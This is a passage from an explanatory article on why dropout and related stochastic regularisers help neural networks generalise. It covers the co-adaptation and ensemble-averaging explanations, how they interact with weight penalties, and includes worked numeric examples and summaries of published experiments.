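# Why dropout and other random regularisers help deep networks generalise, and how their gains combine with weight penalties

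## Dropout, its relatives and weight penalties

Dropout is a technique for training artificial neural networks. It switches off a random part of the network at each training step, and the whole network is used after training. A network trained this way often makes fewer mistakes on new data than the same network trained ordinarily. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), and many related methods have followed. Dropout and these related methods are called stochastic regularisers because they inject randomness into training to improve performance on new data. An older family of methods penalises or limits the size of the network's weights, without using randomness. Practitioners often use both kinds at once.

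A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed activation function (often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero). During training, a loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones, and an optimiser moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The basic optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), calculates each move from a small random batch of examples. The learning rate sets the size of the move.

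### Overfitting and generalisation

A low loss on the training examples is only a means. Suppose that a quantity y in truth equals x, and that four slightly noisy measurements at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 come out as 0.3, 0.7, 2.3 and 2.7. A cubic curve has four adjustable numbers, so it can run through all four points exactly. At x = 4 that curve gives −0.5, where the right answer is 4. The best straight line misses each of the four measurements, by as much as 0.36, and yet gives 3.7 at x = 4. The cubic has fitted the noise along with the trend, which is what overfitting means. (The point x = 4 is a harsh test, since it lies outside the measured range. At x = 0.5 the cubic is off by 0.3 and the line by 0.12.)

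Generalisation is how well a trained network does on data not used in its training, and the generalisation gap is test error minus training error. If we measure squared error and test at x = 4, the cubic's gap is 20.25 and the line's is about 0.02.

Networks have the same problem on a larger scale. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) explain in *Dropout* that, with limited data, many of the relationships a network learns are accidents of the sample and are absent from the test data. One of their networks had more than 65 million parameters and 60,000 training images. The cubic is only a rough guide, though, because more parameters do not always make test performance worse. In *Regularisation in neural networks*, Opperman, Bosman and Malan (2026) review the evidence for "double descent", in which test performance deteriorates as a network approaches the size at which it can just fit its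 training set, then improves again beyond that size.

### The dropout algorithm

Take one layer with output vector $y$, and let $p$ be the keep probability, the chance that a unit stays in. The drop rate is $q = 1 - p$. The forward pass has three steps:

$$r_j \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p), \qquad \tilde{y} = r * y, \qquad z = w \cdot \tilde{y} + b.$$

Dropout first draws a mask $r$, with a one for each unit that is kept and a zero for each unit that is dropped. It then multiplies the units' outputs by the mask, entry by entry. Each unit in the next layer receives the sum of these masked outputs, weighted by $w$, plus a constant $b$.

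Suppose four units output y = (2, 1, 4, 3), and a unit in the next layer has weights w = (0.5, 2, 0.5, 1) and bias b = 0. Without dropout, that unit receives 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 8. With dropout at p = 0.5, the mask (1, 0, 1, 0) changes the outputs to (2, 0, 4, 0), and the sum is 3. The mask (0, 1, 0, 1) gives 5. The average sum over all sixteen possible masks is 4.

Applying a mask leaves a smaller, "thinned" network. A network with n units has 2ⁿ possible thinned networks, which all share the same weights. Srivastava and colleagues draw a new mask for each training example, compute the example's gradient on its thinned network, and average the gradients over the batch, counting zero for any weight that an example's thinned network doesn't use. They usually keep each hidden unit with probability p = 0.5 and each input with p = 0.8. Training takes two to three times as long as it does without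 dropout, which they attribute largely to noisier updates.

At test time every unit is present, so the next unit, which has adjusted to sums that average 4, would receive 8. Two methods correct this. Weight scaling multiplies the outgoing weights by p after training, and the scaled weights (0.25, 1, 0.25, 0.5) applied to the outputs (2, 1, 4, 3) give 4. The other method divides the surviving outputs by p during training and leaves the test network unchanged. A network trained this way does the same job with weights half the size. Under the mask (1, 0, 1, 0) the outputs become (4, 0, 8, 0), the halved weights give the same sum of 3 as before, and the full network gives 4 with no correction. Srivastava and colleagues regard the two methods as equivalent, provided that the learning rate and starting weights are changed to suit. Both methods match the average sum that enters the next unit, but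 not necessarily the average output of that unit, because the activation function is not linear.

The letter p stands for the drop rate in some dropout papers and the keep probability in others. *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee, 2019) uses it for the drop rate, but one sentence in the text mistakenly multiplies the test-time outputs by the drop rate, while the equation correctly uses the keep probability. Such errors probably persist because the two values are equal when the drop rate is one half.

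### The relatives

DropConnect removes individual connections, whereas dropout removes whole units. Wan, Zeiler and colleagues (2013), in *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect*, multiply the weight matrix, entry by entry, by a random matrix of zeros and ones. A unit's output can therefore reach some units in the next layer but not others, while dropout removes it from all of them. They too needed a separate mask for each example, because one mask for a batch of 128 did not regularise enough.

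A second relative, multiplicative Gaussian noise, replaces dropout's zeros and ones with a continuous random factor. When dropout rescales during training, it multiplies each output by 1/p with probability p and by 0 otherwise. This factor has mean 1 and variance $p \cdot (1/p^2) - 1 = (1-p)/p$. Multiplicative Gaussian noise draws its factor from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, so at p = 0.5 the variance is 1. The Gaussian version needs no rescaling at test time.

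Srivastava and colleagues compared ordinary (Bernoulli) dropout with Gaussian noise over ten random seeds. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, dropout had a test error of 1.08 ± 0.04 per cent and Gaussian noise 0.95 ± 0.04 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the errors were 12.6 ± 0.1 and 12.5 ± 0.1 per cent. The difference on MNIST looks real, but the one on CIFAR-10 is no larger than the spread, and the researchers call their results preliminary.

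*Continuous Dropout* (Shen, Tian and colleagues, 2019) ran each method thirty times and again found that the Gaussian version did better than ordinary dropout, with an error of 0.95 per cent against 1.06 on MNIST with ReLU units, and 10.18 against 10.55 on CIFAR-10. Its noise differs from the 2014 version, though, because it has mean 0.5 and is clipped to the range from 0 to 1, so it can still switch a unit off completely. The 2014 result is better evidence of why dropout works. Its normally distributed noise practically never produces an exact zero, yet the benefit was at least as large, so dropout's benefit cannot depend on removing units completely.

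Stochastic depth randomly skips whole blocks of layers in a residual network during training. Each block adds a correction to its input, so skipping a block leaves the input unchanged. In *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016) choose which blocks to skip afresh for each mini-batch. The probability of keeping a block falls linearly from 1 at the input to 0.5 at the last block, so a network with 54 blocks trains with about 40 of them on average, which saves roughly a quarter of the training time. Testing uses every block, with each correction multiplied by the probability of keeping its block during training.

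All these methods add noise in training and usually none at test time, but the original DropConnect also samples at test time. Wan and colleagues objected that averaging before the activation function gives a different result from averaging after it. For example, if a unit's incoming sum is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the ReLU of the mean is 0, but the mean of the ReLU is about 0.4. They therefore approximated each unit's incoming sum by a normal distribution, drew 1,000 samples from it at test time, and averaged the resulting activations.

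### Penalties, weight decay and the max-norm constraint

An explicit penalty is a term in the training loss that puts a cost on some property of the weights. The L2 penalty adds their squared size,

$$f(\theta) + \tfrac{\lambda'}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2,$$

where $f$ is the ordinary loss and $\theta$ stands for all the weights. Its gradient is $\lambda'\theta$, so it pulls on each weight in proportion to that weight's size. The L1 penalty adds the sum of absolute values instead. Its pull is the same for large and small weights, which is why it tends to push small ones all the way to zero.

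Weight decay is a change to the update, and leaves the loss as it is. At each step it shrinks every weight by a small fraction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_t - \alpha \nabla f(\theta_t),$$

with learning rate $\alpha$. Under plain SGD this is the L2 penalty in another guise. A gradient step on the penalised loss subtracts $\alpha\lambda'\theta_t$ from the weights, and the two rules agree exactly when $\lambda' = \lambda/\alpha$. The learning rate in that formula matters for experiments. Srivastava and colleagues advise 10 to 100 times the usual learning rate for dropout networks, and anyone who follows this advice while leaving the L2 coefficient alone has also multiplied the shrinkage per step by 10 to 100.

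L2 penalties and weight decay differ under Adam, a popular optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of how large that gradient has been. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that Adam also divides the gradient of an L2 penalty in this way. Suppose two weights both equal 1 and the penalty pulls on each with strength 0.01. If the typical gradient is 10 for one and 0.1 for the other, the division changes the pulls to 0.001 and 0.1, so the penalty pulls a hundred times less on the weight with the larger gradients. Loshchilov and Hutter's alternative, AdamW, applies the shrinkage separately from the division so that all weights shrink at the same rate. On image classification, it lowered test error by 15 per cent in relative terms. Chou (2025), in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, restricts the equivalence between the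 two methods to unmodified SGD and notes that even without Adam, momentum, which blends each gradient with earlier ones, breaks it. Many papers and software libraries nevertheless use "weight decay" for either method.

A study of dropout alongside weight decay combines two methods whose workings are both in dispute. For weight decay, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) points to evidence that complicates the link between small weights and good generalisation. In its experiments, stronger decay pushed weight matrices towards lower rank, meaning that they acted along fewer independent directions.

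The max-norm constraint sets an upper limit c on the length of each unit's incoming weight vector. If an update makes the vector longer than c, the optimiser scales it back to length c. With c = 3, the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (1.8, 2.4). Unlike a weight penalty, which pulls weights towards zero at every update, the constraint has no effect on vectors within the limit. Hinton and colleagues preferred it because it limits the weights however large the proposed update is, so training can start with a very high learning rate and explore a wider range of weights. Typical values of c are between 3 and 4.

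Three other common methods come up later. Batch normalisation standardises the mean and variance of a layer's activations over each mini-batch. Label smoothing replaces a training example's hard label, which puts all the probability on one class, with a distribution that gives a little probability to the other classes. Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples, such as rotated or flipped images, to the training set.

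### From the first results to two questions

The 2012 version of dropout omitted each hidden unit with probability one half each time a training example was presented, and halved the outgoing weights at test time. Hinton and colleagues meant it to prevent co-adaptation, in which units become useful only in combination with particular other units. On MNIST, the best published result for a standard network without special tricks was 160 test errors. Dropout in the hidden layers reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a fifth of the input pixels reduced it to about 110. Error fell from 16.6 to 15.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 48.6 to 42.4 per cent on a thousand-class subset of ImageNet.

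Some of these comparisons isolate dropout better than others. The MNIST networks used max-norm constraints instead of the usual L2 penalty, so part of their gain may come from the constraint. The ImageNet comparison is cleaner because the network had weight constraints both with and without dropout. But for both photograph datasets, the team chose the architecture that performed best with dropout on held-out data, and the difference might have been smaller against a network chosen to do well without it.

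Two years later Srivastava and colleagues gave the full account, with further tests on speech, text and genetic data, and reported an improvement on every data set. More recent results are less uniform. Opperman and colleagues tested nine regularisers on ten fairly small tabular and image data sets, with fifteen runs each. Dropout significantly improved test scores on two of the ten, and an L2 penalty did so on one. The team suggests that dropout may do little for smaller models and data sets.

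Researchers have proposed that dropout works, when it does, because it makes units less reliant on one another, averages over many networks, amounts to a hidden penalty, or adds useful noise to the updates. Yet Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, still describe theoretical explanations of its success as sparse. A separate, practical question is whether dropout's gains add to those of a weight penalty, so that if the penalty alone cuts test error by one percentage point and dropout alone cuts it by two, using both cuts it by three.

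## Do units stop relying on one another?

The oldest explanation of dropout, from Hinton and colleagues, is that it prevents co-adaptation, in which units help only in combination with particular others. If we measure performance by squared error, a unit is co-adapted to the extent that its effect on the error depends on which other units are present.

Suppose two units feed an output whose correct value is 1. In network A they contribute 5 and −4, and in network B they contribute 0.5 each. Both networks output 1, but removing one unit changes A's output to −4 or 5, and B's only to 0.5.

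| Units present | Squared error in network A (5 and −4) | Squared error in network B (0.5 and 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 16 | 0.25 |
| Second only | 25 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

Network A is strongly co-adapted, because its unit that contributes −4 cuts the error from 16 to 0 if its partner is present but raises it from 1 to 25 if its partner is absent. Network B is not strongly co-adapted, because each of its units lowers the error whether or not its partner is present.

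Reliance is different from correlation, which means that two units' outputs rise and fall together. Suppose two units independently output +1 or −1 at random, and the label is the product of their outputs. The units are uncorrelated, but neither is useful without the other. Conversely, two units with identical outputs are perfectly correlated, but either is enough on its own. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (Lengerich, Xing and Caruana, 2021) makes the same distinction for input variables.

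Redundancy is closer to the opposite of co-adaptation, because several units do the same job and losing one matters little. Srivastava and colleagues considered whether a network might become robust to dropout by making many copies of each unit. They thought this was a poor solution for the same reason that repeating a message is a poor way to send it over a noisy channel. Sparsity means that only a few units are active for any given input, and those few may or may not depend on one another.

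### The argument of 2012 and 2014

The case for the hypothesis has three premises:

1. Ordinary training adjusts each weight given what all the other units are currently doing, so a unit can change in ways that correct another unit's mistakes.
2. Such corrections fit the training set and tend to fail on new data. A large network has many weight settings that fit a small training set almost perfectly, and in nearly all of them the units work together better on that set than on any other.
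3. Random removal makes these arrangements unprofitable, because a unit that helps only beside particular partners will often find itself without them.

The premise about ordinary training just describes gradient descent, and we can check the premise about random removal on the two small networks. If p = 0.5 and we divide the surviving outputs by p, network A's contributions become 10 and −8. Its squared errors under the four equally likely masks are 1, 81, 81 and 1, an average of 41. Network B's contributions become 1 and 1, and its average squared error is 0.5. The ordinary training loss is zero for both networks, but dropout's average loss is much lower for B.

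Srivastava and colleagues support the claim about new data mainly by analogy. They suggest that ten conspiracies of five people will probably cause more havoc than one conspiracy of fifty in which everyone must play their part correctly. The big conspiracy can work if its members have plenty of time to rehearse and conditions don't change, as is the case for a network on its own training set.

Their other analogy is with sexual reproduction, which breaks up sets of genes that work well together because each child takes half its genes from each parent. On one theory of evolution, this favours genes that work well with many different partners, much as dropout is supposed to favour units that work well with many different sets of other units.

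### Pictures of features

The original evidence was visual. Hinton and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with and without dropout and displayed 100 random first-layer features from each, where a feature is the pattern of input pixels a unit responds to. The features looked like strokes with dropout and were hard to interpret without it. The team took this as confirmation that dropout makes features less co-adapted and so improves generalisation.

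Srivastava and colleagues compared two autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. Each had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units, and one used dropout in that layer with p = 0.5. The units in the dropout network seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots, while few units in the other network seemed to detect anything meaningful on their own. The researchers concluded that dropout breaks up co-adaptations, which is "probably the main reason" it lowers generalisation error.

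However, the two autoencoders had similar reconstruction errors on test data, so dropout had not made this network noticeably better on new images. The pictures are also indirect evidence of co-adaptation, because they show a unit's incoming weights, while co-adaptation concerns how useful the unit remains when its partners are removed. Both units in network A could have a crisp stroke as their feature and still depend on each other completely. A direct test would remove units and measure the change in error.

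In the same autoencoders, the mean activation of the hidden units was about 2.0 without dropout and about 0.7 with it. This difference is weak evidence of sparsity, because doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights doubles its activation without changing the network's output. The dropout network's activations also had a sharp peak at zero, which is better evidence, since no such rescaling can turn a positive activation into zero. Dropout therefore probably did make the network sparser, but Srivastava and colleagues call this a side effect, and it is not evidence of whether the active units needed one another.

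### Patterns that need several inputs at once

Later researchers replaced the pictures with numbers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, measure the interaction between two variables i and j, which may be input pixels, words or hidden units. Let f(S) be the network's score when only the variables in the set S are present. The interaction is the average, over many choices of S, of

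$$f(S \cup \{i,j\}) - f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S \cup \{j\}) + f(S).$$

The interaction between two variables is zero if each adds the same amount to the score whether or not the other is present. In the phrase "green hand", meaning a novice, the two words together contribute something that neither contributes alone.

Zhang and colleagues found that the examples a network had overfitted usually showed much stronger interactions than ordinary examples. They also proved that dropout weakens interactions, assuming that most of an interaction's components have the same sign. When they penalised interactions directly, the networks performed better. This is stronger evidence than the link with overfitted examples because it is an intervention, although a penalty can help for reasons its designers did not intend.

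The measure has a problem: its result depends on the choice of score, f. If f is the output of network A, the interaction between its two units is 1 − 5 − (−4) + 0 = 0. If f is the squared error, the interaction is 0 − 16 − 25 + 1 = −40. Units that correct one another by addition therefore show no interaction in the output, even though Hinton and colleagues were worried about this kind of correction.

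Lengerich and colleagues give the sharpest version of the idea. They define a pure interaction of order k as the part of an outcome's variance that a group of k variables explains and no smaller group can. Dropout leaves all k variables in place with probability

$$p^k,$$

which for p = 0.5 is 0.5 for a single variable, 0.25 for a pair and 0.125 for a triple. (Their text gives 12.5 per cent for a group of four, but their own formula gives 6.25.) The average training signal from the pattern shrinks by the same factor, so the network learns patterns that need many variables more slowly. With dropout on the inputs, k counts inputs; with dropout in a hidden layer, it counts the units of that layer.

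The formula assumes that nothing rescales the surviving values. Dividing them by p restores the average of a product, but dropout still weakens what the network learns. Let the target X be the product of k independent random signs, and let the full network output aX. Under dropout the output is aX/pᵏ with probability pᵏ and zero otherwise, which makes the expected squared error

$$\frac{a^2}{p^k} - 2a + 1.$$

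This is lowest at a = pᵏ. At p = 0.5, the best full network reproduces a single-input pattern at half strength, a two-input pattern at a quarter and a three-input pattern at an eighth.

At ordinary drop rates, this shrinkage offsets much, but not all, of the growth in the number of possible patterns. Among 25 inputs there are 25 single variables, 300 pairs and 2,300 triples. Multiplying by pᵏ at p = 0.5 reduces these to 12.5, 75 and 287.5, which still rise with k. Lengerich and colleagues' argument that the shrinkage effectively cancels the growth is therefore too strong for these rates.

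Their main experiment used data with nothing to learn. They generated 1,500 examples with 25 random inputs and a target independent of all of them, so any pattern a network found was an accident of the sample. To measure these patterns, they fitted decision trees to the network's outputs, starting with trees that could use only one variable and then using deeper trees for whatever remained. Dropout on the inputs and dropout in the hidden layers both reduced the total strength of the false patterns. In a network with 32 units per layer, the share from low-order patterns rose steadily with the drop rate, so dropout had reduced the higher-order ones proportionally more.

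On the same kind of data, strong weight decay had only a modest effect on interactions, and matching dropout's effect took so much decay that training became unstable. Above a coefficient of 0.2, the networks learned constant functions. Early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted the training set completely, did not act specifically on interactions either. It did work well with dropout, because networks tend to learn simple patterns first and dropout delays the complicated ones further. If the result on weight decay holds outside simulations, dropout and weight decay remove partly different errors, so their gains could add up.

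Dropout also weakens real patterns that depend on several inputs. Lengerich and colleagues tested this on a text data set with 20 classes. They added k random numbers between 0 and 1 to every document, along with a 21st class that was correct whenever all k numbers exceeded 0.5. The best drop rate fell from 0.375 with one added number to 0.25 with two and 0.125 with three. On records of bicycle hire in New York, where demand depends on combinations of hour, day and week, they found that the best drop rate was zero. This result is harder to interpret because the data set is also large, and they advise less dropout for large data sets anyway.

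### Can dropout cause co-adaptation?

Helmbold and Long (2017), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, found that dropout can create the kind of reliance between units that it is supposed to break up. In their task, one training example has all inputs 0 and answer 0, and the other has all inputs 1 and answer 1. Adding up the inputs with positive weights solves the task, so no negative weights are needed.

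But dropout on the inputs makes the sum noisy. If two inputs both equal 1, p = 0.5 and the survivors are doubled, a hidden unit with weights (1, 1) receives 0, 2, 2 or 4, depending on the mask. Two ReLU units with weights (1, 0) and (−1, 1) can replace it. The second is active only when dropout removes the first input and keeps the second. Its negative weight serves only to cancel noise that dropout introduced. The two outputs add up to 0, 2, 2 or 2, so the total no longer varies unless both inputs are dropped.

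Helmbold and Long show that, with two inputs and very wide hidden layers, a network built on this principle has an average dropout loss of about 1/10, while no network with only non-negative weights can get below 1/8. They prove a similar result for more than 18 inputs. The network in their proof also contains many copies of the same block of units, which protect it against dropout in the hidden layer. Srivastava and colleagues dismissed copying as a poor defence, but it works well enough here because the layers can be as wide as necessary.

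The theorems concern the lowest possible dropout loss, which training may not reach. Helmbold and Long therefore trained 1,000 pairs of small networks from identical starting weights, using dropout on only one of each pair. Dropout tended to produce more negative weights, but far from always. The dropout network ended up with more than its partner in 584 pairs, fewer in 338 and the same number in 78.

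Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout: Explicit Forms and Capacity Control*, reply that dropout does prevent co-adaptation. By co-adaptation they mean that a small subset of hidden units dominates the network's output. They define the flow ψ of a unit as its typical activation times the size of its outgoing weight, and for a layer of n units they calculate

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_i \psi_i}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \psi_i^2}}.$$

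This equals 1 if all units contribute equally, and 1/√n if a single unit does everything. In a network with one hidden layer, dropout in that layer adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared flows. For a given total flow, that sum is smallest when the flows are equal. Two units with flows of 0.5 each have a sum of squares of 0.5, against 1 if one unit carries the whole load. Dropout therefore favours an even spread. (Arora and colleagues also use this penalty to bound the generalisation gap.)

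The measure was tested on networks that tell the digits 4 and 7 apart, with results averaged over 50 runs. Higher drop rates gave more equal contributions and a smaller generalisation gap at every width. Wider networks had less equal contributions and a larger gap. These results fit the claim that co-adaptation harms generalisation, but they cannot establish it, because the drop rate and the width may affect the gap in other ways. Plain SGD without dropout also favoured fairly equal contributions.

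The two teams mostly mean different things by co-adaptation. Helmbold and Long mean weights that adjust to one another to cancel dropout's noise, whereas Arora and colleagues mean how evenly the units contribute. Network A, whose units contribute 5 and −4, scores 0.99 on the evenness measure, close to the best possible, even though neither unit is useful without the other. A network in which one unit contributes 1 and the other nothing gets the worst possible score for two units, 0.71, even though neither unit depends on the other. Arora and colleagues also drop only hidden units, so their networks have no input noise to cancel. Both results can be true. Helmbold and Long's sense is closer to the original one, and in that sense dropout discourages some co-adaptations and encourages others.

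### Exact results for two-layer networks

Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025), in *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, still describe the co-adaptation account as hypothetical, and one of their results raises a further problem for it. They study two-layer networks as the width grows without limit. Unless the learning rate is impractically small, dropout becomes equivalent to calculating the outputs and gradients with every unit present, then skipping the updates of a random subset of units. Since this procedure never removes a unit from the calculation, the absence of other units cannot explain any improvement dropout brings to such networks. The theorem describes training, though, and does not establish how well the trained network generalises.

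Mori and Mignacco calculate performance on new data in a model simple enough to solve. A fixed "teacher" network labels random examples, and noise with standard deviation σ corrupts the labels. A two-layer "student" network learns from one new example at each step. A set of differential equations describes the student's training and becomes exact as the number of inputs to the network grows. A simulation with 50,000 inputs agreed closely with the equations.

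In their basic case the teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two. Each student unit's weight vector splits into a multiple of the teacher's vector $w^*$ and a leftover part:

$$w_i = R_i\, w^* + \tilde{w}_i.$$

The leftover $\tilde{w}_i$ is noise the unit picked up from random inputs, wrong labels and its starting weights. The student adds its two units' outputs, so the leftovers partly cancel if they point in unrelated directions and reinforce each other if they point the same way.

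Without dropout, both units train on the same examples and pick up much the same noise. With dropout at p = 0.68, both train on 46 per cent of examples, only one trains on 44 per cent, and neither trains on the remaining 10 per cent. At σ = 0.3, dropout greatly reduced the correlation between the two leftovers. The error on new data also fell substantially, even though each unit received fewer updates and so matched the teacher less closely.

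The equations for the start of training, from very small weights, show where the reduction comes from. The squared length of each unit's weight vector grows in proportion to p, because the unit is present for that fraction of the steps. The overlap between the two vectors grows in proportion to p², because both units must be present at once. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore p. At this stage the student's output is close to zero whichever units are present, so dropping one unit barely changes the error signal for the other. The vectors point in different directions because the units miss different updates, as also happens in the wide networks of Chizat and colleagues.

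Mori and Mignacco describe this as dropout reducing harmful co-adaptation, but Hinton and colleagues described a different arrangement in 2012, in which one unit's mistake cancels another's on the training set. In Mori and Mignacco's case, the two units make the same mistake and would do better if their mistakes were unrelated. The benefit arises when the output layer combines the units, so it closely resembles the benefit of averaging.

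The best drop rate rises with the amount of label noise. For the early stage of training with these two student units and a learning rate of 1, the formula for the best keep probability reduces to

$$4p^2 + 3p = \frac{6}{1 + 3\sigma^2}.$$

With clean labels this gives p = 0.91, a drop rate of 0.09. The best drop rate rises to 0.23 at σ = 0.3 and 0.66 at σ = 1. The best rate also rises with the number of hidden units in the student, since more units can then share the same noise.

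Several features of the model limit how far these numbers carry over. The student never sees an example twice, so it cannot memorise its training set, which is usually a large part of overfitting. The benefit also depends on the learning rate. In the early stage, when the learning rate and drop rate are optimised together, the best drop rate is zero. Later, with a very small learning rate, the best drop rate stays below 1/12 and the improvement is modest. A small learning rate filters out the noise even without dropout, but it slows training.

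Heavy dropout can also stop the student from learning the structure of the task. When the teacher has several hidden units, an ordinary student first reaches a plateau where each of its units resembles all the teacher's units equally. Its units later specialise, each aligning with a different teacher unit. Below a critical keep probability, the student never leaves the plateau. Accordingly, Mori and Mignacco found that little or no dropout worked best in long runs with little label noise. With more noise (σ = 1), a student with p = 0.7 that had not specialised beat one with p = 0.96 that had. At intermediate noise, stronger dropout was better in shorter runs and weaker dropout in longer ones, which suggests that the drop rate should change during training. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) uses the same model to derive the best schedule of drop rates for a given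 level of label noise.

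## Does dropout average many networks?

In Mori and Mignacco's model, dropout helps because the output layer combines units that have picked up different noise. Hinton and colleagues claimed more broadly in 2012 that dropout trains a huge number of different networks at once, and that the full network approximately averages their predictions at test time.

### Why averaging lowers error

Suppose the right answer is 4 and two networks predict 3 and 6. Their squared errors are 1 and 4, an average of 2.5. The average of their predictions is 4.5, which has a squared error of only 0.25. In general, for predictions $y_i$ with average $\bar y$ and a correct answer $t$,

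$$(\bar y - t)^2 = \text{mean of } (y_i - t)^2 \; - \; \text{mean of } (y_i - \bar y)^2.$$

The last term is the variance of the predictions, so averaging helps exactly to the extent that the networks disagree. If M networks have errors with mean zero, variance v and correlation ρ between each pair, the variance of the averaged error is

$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

With ρ = 0.5, even a million networks can do no more than halve it.

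Hinton and colleagues point out that, with one hidden layer and linear outputs, the full network's squared error is always lower than the average squared error of the thinned networks, unless they all agree. For classification, the full network likewise gives the correct answer a higher log probability than the thinned networks do on average. But each thinned network lacks about half the hidden units, which makes it easier to beat than an ordinary network trained without dropout. The guarantee therefore cannot by itself explain why dropout improves on ordinary training.

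Dropout directly trains only a tiny fraction of the possible thinned networks. One of the 2012 MNIST networks had 1,600 hidden units and so more than 10⁴⁸¹ possible thinned networks. Training made 3,000 passes through 60,000 images, so it could have used at most 180 million of them. If the others predict well, it is because they share weights with the few that were trained.

### The geometric mean

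For a network with one hidden layer, dropout in that layer only, and a softmax output, weight scaling computes an exact average of all the thinned networks. Softmax turns a score for each class into a probability by exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum. If the hidden units output $h_j$, the score and probability of class k under mask r are

$$s_k(r) = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\, r_j h_j, \qquad P_k(r) = \frac{e^{s_k(r)}}{Z(r)}, \qquad Z(r) = \sum_c e^{s_c(r)}.$$

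Let π(r) be the probability of drawing mask r. The geometric mean of the class's probability, with each mask weighted by π(r), is

$$\prod_r P_k(r)^{\pi(r)} = \frac{e^{\sum_r \pi(r)\, s_k(r)}}{\prod_r Z(r)^{\pi(r)}}.$$

The denominator is the same for every class, so it cancels when we divide by the sum over classes to make the probabilities add up to 1. In the numerator, each $r_j$ averages to p, which leaves the exponent

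$$b_k + \sum_j p\, w_{kj}\, h_j.$$

The full network computes the average of the thinned networks' scores when its outgoing weights are multiplied by p. Its output is therefore the normalised geometric mean of their predictions.

We can check this with two hidden units and two classes, A and B. Let B's score be 0, let the units add 4 and −2 to A's score, and let p = 0.5.

| Units kept | Score of A | Probability of A | Probability of B |
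|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| First only | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Second only | −2 | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Both | 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 |

The geometric means of the last two columns are 0.476 and 0.175, and dividing the first by their sum gives 0.731. Weight scaling halves the contributions to 2 and −1, so A's score is 1 and its probability is e/(1 + e), which is also 0.731. The arithmetic mean of A's probability is 0.62, so the two kinds of average can differ considerably even when both give the same class the higher probability.

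### Deeper networks

The proof requires the hidden outputs $h_j$ to be the same under every mask. If dropout also acts on an earlier layer, they change with that layer's mask, which affects the output through an activation function. Suppose a ReLU unit in the second hidden layer receives 3 from one unit and −2 from another. At p = 0.5, its four possible sums are 0, 3, −2 and 1, which the ReLU turns into 0, 3, 0 and 1, an average of 1. Weight scaling gives a sum, and therefore an output, of 0.5, half the true average.

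*Maxout Networks*, a 2013 paper that used dropout with a new kind of unit, noted that the approximation worked well in deep networks but that nobody had characterised it mathematically. Baldi and Sadowski (2013), in *Understanding Dropout*, did so for logistic units, whose activation function σ is a smooth curve from 0 to 1. Let O be a unit's output, S the sum it receives and G* the normalised geometric mean of O over all masks. For each unit,

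$$E(O) \approx G^*(O), \qquad G^*(O) = \sigma(E(S)), \qquad E(S) = \sum_j w_j\, p_j\, E(O_j),$$

where E is the average over masks and the sum runs over the units that feed this one. Applying these equations layer by layer gives weight scaling. Only the replacement of the arithmetic mean by the geometric one is approximate. If V is the variance of the unit's output across masks, the error is roughly

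$$E(O) - G^*(O) \approx \frac{V\,(1 - 2E(O))}{1 - 2V}.$$

The error is therefore small if the output hardly changes from mask to mask, or if it averages close to 0.5. Baldi and Sadowski's upper bound on the error, 2E(O)(1 − E(O))|1 − 2E(O)|, can reach 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, although they describe the error as always small. The formula is unreliable for outputs far from 0.5. In the two-unit example, it gives a difference of 0.04, but the true difference is 0.11.

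Their simulation was more reassuring. They trained an MNIST network with four hidden layers of 1,200 units, then ran it on a fixed input with 10,000 random masks. The error formula was accurate. The gap between the true average and the weight-scaled output grew only for active units, and very slowly from layer to layer. Dropout had left most units nearly inactive, which kept the sums entering the next layer fairly stable.

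Srivastava and colleagues tested the weight-scaling approximation on MNIST's test images. They compared it with Monte Carlo averaging, which samples thinned networks for each image and averages their predictions. Monte Carlo averaging needed about 50 samples to match the error rate of weight scaling. With more samples its error was slightly lower, but the difference was well within one standard deviation.

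Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013), in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, avoided sampling error by running all 2²⁰ masks, about a million, on every test example. This was feasible because their ReLU networks had only two hidden layers of ten units each. They trained 50 networks on each of seven two-class tasks, such as telling a 1 from a 7. The error rate of weight scaling did not differ significantly from that of the exact geometric mean on any of the tasks. The error rates of the geometric and arithmetic means never differed by more than 0.75 percentage points. But an error rate depends only on which class gets the highest probability, so probabilities of 0.73 and 0.62 in the two-unit example would count as equally good.

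### The dropout boosting experiment

A good approximation to the average is not evidence that averaging improves generalisation. Warde-Farley and colleagues therefore designed a control, dropout boosting, which uses the same random masks but a different training signal. It is named after boosting, which trains each new model to correct the mistakes that the existing models still make when combined.

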